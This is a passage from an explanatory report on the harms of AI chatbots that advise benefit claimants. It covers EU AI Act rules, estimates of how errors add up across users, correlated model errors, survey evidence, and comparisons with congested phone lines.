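A disclaimer can affect what people do and who pays if they are wrong. Jo and colleagues' interviews with SNAP applicants suggested that it may not make people more careful.

A disclaimer may have more effect in court than in preventing errors, because an agency can use the warning to argue that relying on the AI's answer was unreasonable. The user can then be left to bear the loss. The disclaimer also doesn't protect third parties, such as a tenant whose landlord consulted New York City's MyCity chatbot.

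Specific warnings would be more useful than general disclaimers. "This answer may be wrong" applies to every answer, so readers don't learn what to check. A SNAP claimant who reads "The rule is different if you are over 59 or disabled" can tell whether the answer about her bus fares might be wrong for her. A specific warning takes more work to write, and the system has to find the exception first, but it could prevent the loss, while a general disclaimer only determines who bears it.

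### What the EU requires of benefits systems

The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent some of these errors. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to Recital 58, this is because people who apply for these benefits typically depend on them and are "in a vulnerable position" in relation to the authorities.

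The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep records and make sure people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate enough for its purpose. A public body that uses such a system must assess its effects on fundamental rights and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation.

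Most of these rules are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because the technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The dates that now apply, including those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerability | In force since 2 February 2025 |
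| Enforcement of that ban, and duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for new benefit eligibility systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for public authorities' older eligibility systems | 2 August 2030 |

An older system has to comply sooner if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. If it doesn't, an authority could use an older benefits system until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, though data protection and equality law would still apply.

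### Which tools the EU rules cover

The Commission has published examples to help agencies work out which tools count as high-risk. Those in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include:

| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a caseworker whether someone should get unemployment benefit | Yes |
| Flags benefit applications for a fraud check by a person | Yes |
| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application | Yes |
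| Gives a caseworker facts from the file, such as the applicant's age | No, if the caseworker reviews them |
| Matches people to support services and fills in draft applications, using anonymised data | No |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat fraud checks sensibly, pointing out that a flag can itself lead to delay or suspension. In the Dutch affair, the model only selected people for review, but their trouble started with that selection. The draft excludes tax remission, the cancellation of tax someone owes, because it is not a benefit as such, but losing £500 of tax relief might affect a poor household about as much as losing £500 of benefits.

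The Act also has a larger gap, which is that it does not cover software that only applies rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside it. Data protection law could still apply, because it restricts fully automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation* compares how the two laws treat such systems. The distinction makes little sense for claimants, since simple arithmetic can produce a false debt as easily as a neural network can.

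It is also unclear whether the high-risk rules cover systems that advise the public. The Commission's examples for benefits do not include a chatbot that answers claimants' questions. For consumer credit, however, the Commission says a system is not high-risk if it only helps people with their applications, even if it tells them how particular answers might affect their chances. By that reasoning, a European version of the chatbot that told the woman not to report her brother's gift would probably not be high-risk, though one that worked out whether she personally qualified might be. Agencies would still have to tell users that they were dealing with AI.

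This means lighter rules apply to the advice people act on than to the decision that follows. There is some logic to this, because a claimant can ignore advice but not a decision. But if a wrong answer stops someone from applying, there is no decision for the stricter rules to cover.

In urgent mental health care, however, the Commission treats a chatbot as high-risk if it judges how urgently someone contacting a crisis service needs help. A chatbot that took over this task at a helpline would therefore have to meet the stricter rules from December 2027.

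### The ban on exploiting vulnerability

The AI Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but the harm does not have to be intentional. Fines for companies can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies.

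The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interprets vulnerability in a way that covers many people who use benefits services. Extreme poverty counts, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count too. Loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. One example of a banned practice is software that targets people in poor areas with advertisements for predatory loans. A chatbot that steered people in debt towards such loans could be illegal for the same reason.

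Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to break this ban. The Commission does not automatically treat unintended bias against poor people as exploitation, and a service is not exploitative merely because disabled people can't use it. A separate ban covers harmful deception, but a chatbot that occasionally invents a false answer may fall outside it if the developer has warned users and added suitable safeguards. The Commission is stricter about systems meant for sensitive uses such as health, because serious harm is more likely.

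The Commission considers it exploitation if an organisation knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against people in a vulnerable economic situation, expects significant harm and does nothing to correct it. An agency that tests its chatbot on different groups could therefore increase its legal risk if it ignores what it finds. This might discourage agencies from testing, and an agency that never looks for such differences is unlikely to fix them. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the tests.

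## How individual errors add up across a population

Pilots can show how often a chatbot is wrong, but not how many people its mistakes will hurt. Nobody has counted them, so the only way to get a figure is to multiply several estimates:

people harmed = questions × share answered × share wrong × share acted on × share not caught × share with serious loss

Take a million questions. If a chatbot answers 88% of them and gets 10% of those answers wrong, as GOV.UK Chat's pilots suggest, it gives 88,000 faulty answers. Suppose that people act on 30% of these, that half of those mistakes go uncaught, and that 10% of the uncaught ones cause a serious loss, such as a debt the person can't repay. Then

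1,000,000 × 0.88 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 1,320

The last three shares are assumptions, and the total depends heavily on them:

| Assumption | Starting value | If lower | People harmed | If higher | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on | 30% | 10% | 440 | 75% | 3,300 |
| Not caught | 50% | 25% | 660 | 80% | 2,112 |
| Serious loss | 10% | 2% | 264 | 25% | 3,300 |
| All three together | | | 44 | | 13,200 |

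The highest total is 300 times the lowest, so 1,320 is an illustration and not a forecast.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on the first assumption, from a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute with 2,302 adults. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of this group said they had followed its advice, and the rate was still above 60% when the stakes were high. That suggests the assumed 30% is too low. But 59.5% of a control group, who had only chatted about hobbies, also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the answers probably included many trivial suggestions. The advice was also rarely harmful. Without the trial's safety filter, 22 participants would have seen a potentially harmful message.

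On the second assumption, F-Secure's *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026) found that 35.5% of users rarely or never check a chatbot's answers and another 34.6% check only sometimes. F-Secure sells security software, and people may overstate how often they check. There seems to be no good evidence on what share of mistakes cause a serious loss.

The formula may also undercount harm, because it leaves out the 120,000 questions that got no answer and harm to third parties, such as a tenant whose landlord got bad advice. It may overcount the people harmed, because it counts every harmful answer as a different person. People in GOV.UK Chat's web pilot asked about 2.4 questions each, so a million questions would come from roughly 425,000 people, and a few of them might be harmed twice.

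### Where the losses fall

The estimate of 1,320 treats every user as average. Suppose instead that one fifth of users have no savings, little spare time and nobody to ask for a second opinion. The chatbot is wrong 10% of the time for everyone, but what happens next differs:

| | Four fifths of users | One fifth of users | Average or total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 70,400 | 17,600 | 88,000 |
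| Acted on | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Not caught | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Serious loss | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| People harmed | 352 | 2,376 | 2,728 |

The averages are the same as before, but the number of people harmed has more than doubled, and 87% of them belong to the smaller group. As with the six steps from question to harm, multiplying averages underestimates the number of people harmed when the failures cluster in the same people.

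People with few alternatives may also use chatbots more. According to US survey figures in Medical Economics (2026), 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% called affordability a major reason for using it. These people have the most to lose from wrong answers, though they may also benefit most from accurate advice.

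### One mistake for everyone

Now suppose that 10,000 people ask the same question about the same rule, and that the chance of a wrong answer is 10%. If each person asks a different clerk, and the clerks err independently, they mislead about 1,000 people. The *standard deviation*, a measure of how far the number typically strays from its average, is

√(10,000 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 30

so the number will nearly always be between 900 and 1,100. If a single chatbot is either right for everyone or wrong for everyone, it misleads nobody 90% of the time and all 10,000 people 10% of the time. The average is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is

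10,000 × √(0.10 × 0.90) = 3,000

Over a thousand unrelated questions like this one, most of these swings would cancel out, and the chatbot would mislead about a million people in total, with a standard deviation of about 95,000. But this averaging doesn't help people who all depend on one rule. If the chatbot is wrong about hospital fares, every disabled claimant who asks about them gets the wrong answer.

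Real systems fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors that two people receive, then for n people and an error rate of p,

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation for 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 301 |
| 0.1 | 949 |
| 0.68 | 2,474 |
| 1 | 3,000 |

Clerks' errors are not fully independent either, because clerks share manuals and training. An out-of-date form, like the one the Navy gave Charles Richmond, can mislead everyone who visits the office that uses it. Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors makes the standard deviation of the total number of errors ten times larger.

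*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of the same model made the same mistakes on forecasting questions. It found a correlation of 0.68, with a range from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Members of the public word their questions differently, which probably makes errors less uniform. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning and gave them to 13 models, most of which are now out of date. The rewording barely changed average accuracy, but it did change individual answers. On one set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, yet about 21% of the questions were marked differently depending on the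 wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave the same answer to all six versions of a multiple-choice question about 70% to 85% of the time.

In tests by Faghih and colleagues, larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent. Better chatbots will therefore probably make fewer mistakes, but each mistake may reach a larger share of the people who ask.

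### Finding the mistake once

The advantage of a shared error is that an agency can correct it for everyone at once. Suppose the 10,000 people ask their question over 100 days, at 100 a day. If the chatbot is wrong and the agency fixes it at the end of the fifth day, 500 people get the wrong answer instead of 10,000. The chatbot had a 10% chance of being wrong, so the average number misled falls from 1,000 to 50. The clerks would still mislead about 1,000, because correcting one clerk doesn't correct the others.

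The agency can also look for everyone who received the wrong answer, if it keeps the conversations and knows who the users were. Wrong answers given by phone are harder to trace.

But somebody has to notice the mistake first. If one misled person in 1,000 complains, the chatbot will mislead 1,000 people on average before the first complaint. In this example, that takes ten days. It could take far longer if the chatbot wrongly tells people that they don't qualify. The agency then has to act. New York was slow to act on MyCity, as was Australia on Robodebt, which raised false debts against about 433,000 people.

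Agencies could find some errors sooner by asking the chatbot each common question in several wordings and having staff check any answers that disagree. This wouldn't catch mistakes the chatbot makes every time. Rewording also works better as a test than as an automatic fix. When Faghih and colleagues had models reword a question before answering it, most gave slightly more correct answers, but some also gave many more wrong ones because they declined less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%.

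### When every source makes the same mistake

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer might check it with a charity's chatbot or a commercial one, but this helps less if they all run on the same model. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or similar ones, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*.

The best-known result comes from a theoretical model in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), in which two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a more accurate ranking from a supplier that sells the same ranking to both. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if neither bought it.

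This happens because the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list. If the list wrongly ranks a weak candidate second, that firm hires them. If it had made its own ranking, it might have spotted someone better.

The result depends on competition for a limited number of candidates, so it doesn't apply directly to SNAP, where approving one person's claim doesn't prevent approving another's. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. But overall welfare doesn't show how individuals fare. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research in which monoculture could help applicants find a match but made outcomes more variable for those at high risk.

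The concern that matters more for public services is that the same person might fail everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this with a ratio:

H = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the systems failed independently

If three advice services are each wrong for 10% of people and their mistakes are independent, 1 person in 1,000 gets three wrong answers. If all three run on the same system and make identical mistakes, 1 person in 10 does. H, the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected from independent mistakes, is then 100.

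Bommasani and colleagues trained models on census and credit records to predict outcomes such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. When the models shared exactly the same training data, they generally failed the same individuals more often, even though their average accuracy changed little. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compared groups could miss it. Building systems on a shared base model had mixed effects, and in the image tests, models trained from scratch were the most likely to fail on the same people.

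Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

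*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figures come from another study and because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that always forecast 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that models can agree simply because some questions are hard for all of them.

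Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced expert human forecasters, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. People who want to check a chatbot's answer are probably still better off asking a caseworker or reading the official rule than asking another chatbot.

### What people say in surveys

Surveys can find people who never complained to anyone. Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults online in July 2026 for Uswitch, a price comparison service. It asked the 837 who had used AI for advice whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that was wrong and "caused a real problem". Of these, 23% said yes, 64% said no and 13% weren't sure.

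Uswitch turned this into a headline that chatbots had "harmed" more than five million Britons. But the most common problem was embarrassment or upset (30%), followed by financial loss (25%), health scares (24%) and damaged relationships (21%). The estimate that 1.3 million people lost money is based on about 48 respondents. People who join online panels may also use chatbots more than others. Uswitch has a commercial interest because it wants press coverage and may lose website visits when people ask a chatbot which deal to choose.

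The survey is compatible with the estimate of 1,320 harms per million questions. At that rate, someone who had asked 200 questions would have about a 23% chance of being harmed at least once. The match is partly luck, because the survey covers general chatbots and counts problems much milder than a serious loss.

No official or academic survey seems to have measured harm from government chatbots, but there is better evidence on AI health advice. The most useful survey is by the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profit organisations. It covered more than 5,500 US adults between October and December 2025, according to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026). Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 11% said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Some of them may have avoided harm by ignoring the advice,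 and the figure leaves out anyone who received unsafe advice without recognising it.

The same survey also asked about benefits. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports that 46% felt more confident talking to medical professionals, 22% believed AI had helped them identify a concern sooner and 14% had skipped a visit to the doctor. Skipping a visit could save an unnecessary trip or dangerously delay care, and respondents may not yet have known which it had done. In Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026), nearly all the people who used chatbots for health found the information helpful, but they too may not yet have known how it affected their health.

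Collections of cases produce much smaller numbers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched public records for suicides and self-harm linked to chatbots. After removing duplicates and general reports, it found one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 reports by inviting people to describe what had happened to them or to someone they knew. As with other case reports, neither collection can be used to calculate how often these harms occur.

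### What a phone queue costs

To estimate net harm, we subtract the harm people would suffer without the chatbot. Some of that harm comes from benefits people never claim, which one estimate puts at £24 billion a year in Britain, and some comes from people trying to claim but not getting through.

Missouri's SNAP phone lines were so congested that a federal judge ruled against the state in *Holmes v. Knodell*. Applicants had to complete an interview, usually by phone, and some called ten or twenty times without reaching anyone. In one month of 2023, half of all denials were for missed interviews rather than ineligibility.

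*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses the court's records to model these queues. SNAP applicants have no alternative, so most of those who hang up call back and make the queue longer. At one call centre, 52 staff faced about 2,930 calls a day, but the researchers estimate that only about 620 came from new applicants. The rest were mostly from people calling back, and some were from people renewing their benefits. Callers who got through had waited almost two hours. Keeping the average wait below a minute would take 194 staff, compared with 125 under a standard model, which assumes that callers who hang up never call back.

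In an overloaded call centre, the model gives a simple result:

applicants lost per day = new applicants per day − k × staff × successful calls per staff member per day

Here k is the share of successful calls left for new applicants after renewals. Because the number of staff and the number of calls each can handle are multiplied together, a chatbot that makes calls shorter helps as much as hiring more people. It also means that cutting staff can cancel the gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 new people apply each day, k is 0.4, and 50 staff each complete 20 successful calls:

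| Change | Applicants lost per day |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Chatbot makes calls 20% shorter | 100 |
| Chatbot makes calls 20% shorter, and the agency cuts a fifth of its staff | 200 |
| Chatbot doesn't shorten calls, and the agency cuts a fifth of its staff | 280 |
| Chatbot gives wrong instructions, so a tenth of successful calls now fail | 240 |

If a chatbot told applicants to have the wrong documents ready, they would have to call again, and other callers would wait longer. A chatbot's mistakes can therefore harm applicants who never used it.

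A chatbot can't take over the interviews, because federal rules reserve eligibility work for certain public employees. It could answer simple questions and help people prepare. Missouri thought it needed at least 150 more staff to get waits below two minutes. Daw and colleagues estimate it could reach that target with no extra staff if calls were 75% shorter, or with 50 extra staff if they were 50% shorter. At the call centre above, a 75% cut would reduce the average call from 22 minutes to less than six, which seems too much to expect from a chatbot.

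The researchers' figures are rough because the records don't show who called back or who gave up, so they had to assume plausible rates. Their model also suggests that having people renew their benefits once a year instead of every six months would help, without any AI. AI advice should be compared with changes like this as well as with the existing queue.

### Subtracting the harm that would have happened anyway

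Suppose a million questions go either to a chatbot or to a phone line that only half of callers can reach. Suppose also that the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and phone staff 5% of the time, and that 1.5% of wrong answers from either source cause a serious loss, as in the first estimate.

| | Chatbot only | Phone line only |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 880,000 | 500,000 |
| Wrong answers | 88,000 | 25,000 |
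| Serious losses from wrong answers | 1,320 | 375 |
| Unanswered | 120,000 | 500,000 |
| Total if 0.1% of unanswered questions cause a serious loss | 1,440 | 875 |
| Total if 1% do | 2,520 | 5,375 |

The chatbot causes 945 more serious losses through wrong answers but leaves 380,000 fewer questions unanswered. It does less harm overall if more than

945 / 380,000 ≈ 0.25%

of unanswered questions lead to a serious loss, or about 1 in 400. That is plausible for an applicant who must complete a step within 30 days, but not for someone who just wants to know when a payment will arrive. The best choice may therefore differ by question.

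The comparison also depends on the assumed staff error rate, which may be too low. Unaided caseworkers in Los Angeles got only 49% of difficult SNAP questions right, though they couldn't look anything up. If staff were wrong as often as the chatbot, the phone line's losses from wrong answers would double to 750. The chatbot would then lead to fewer losses overall than the phone line if just 0.15% of unanswered questions caused a serious loss.

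An agency could use the chatbot and keep the phone line for the 120,000 questions the chatbot couldn't answer. Staff would answer about 6,000 of those wrongly, causing 90 more serious losses and bringing the total to 1,410, but everyone would get an answer. Staff would still have time for another 380,000 questions, so they could also take the ones where a mistake would do the most damage. If the agency closed the phone line to save money, it would lose both protections.

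This table leaves out the good that correct answers do. The chatbot gives 792,000 of them, so if 1 in 600 led someone to a benefit worth as much as the average serious loss, the gains would match the 1,320 losses. But the gains might go mostly to confident users who describe their circumstances well, and the losses mostly to people who have no savings and nobody to check with.
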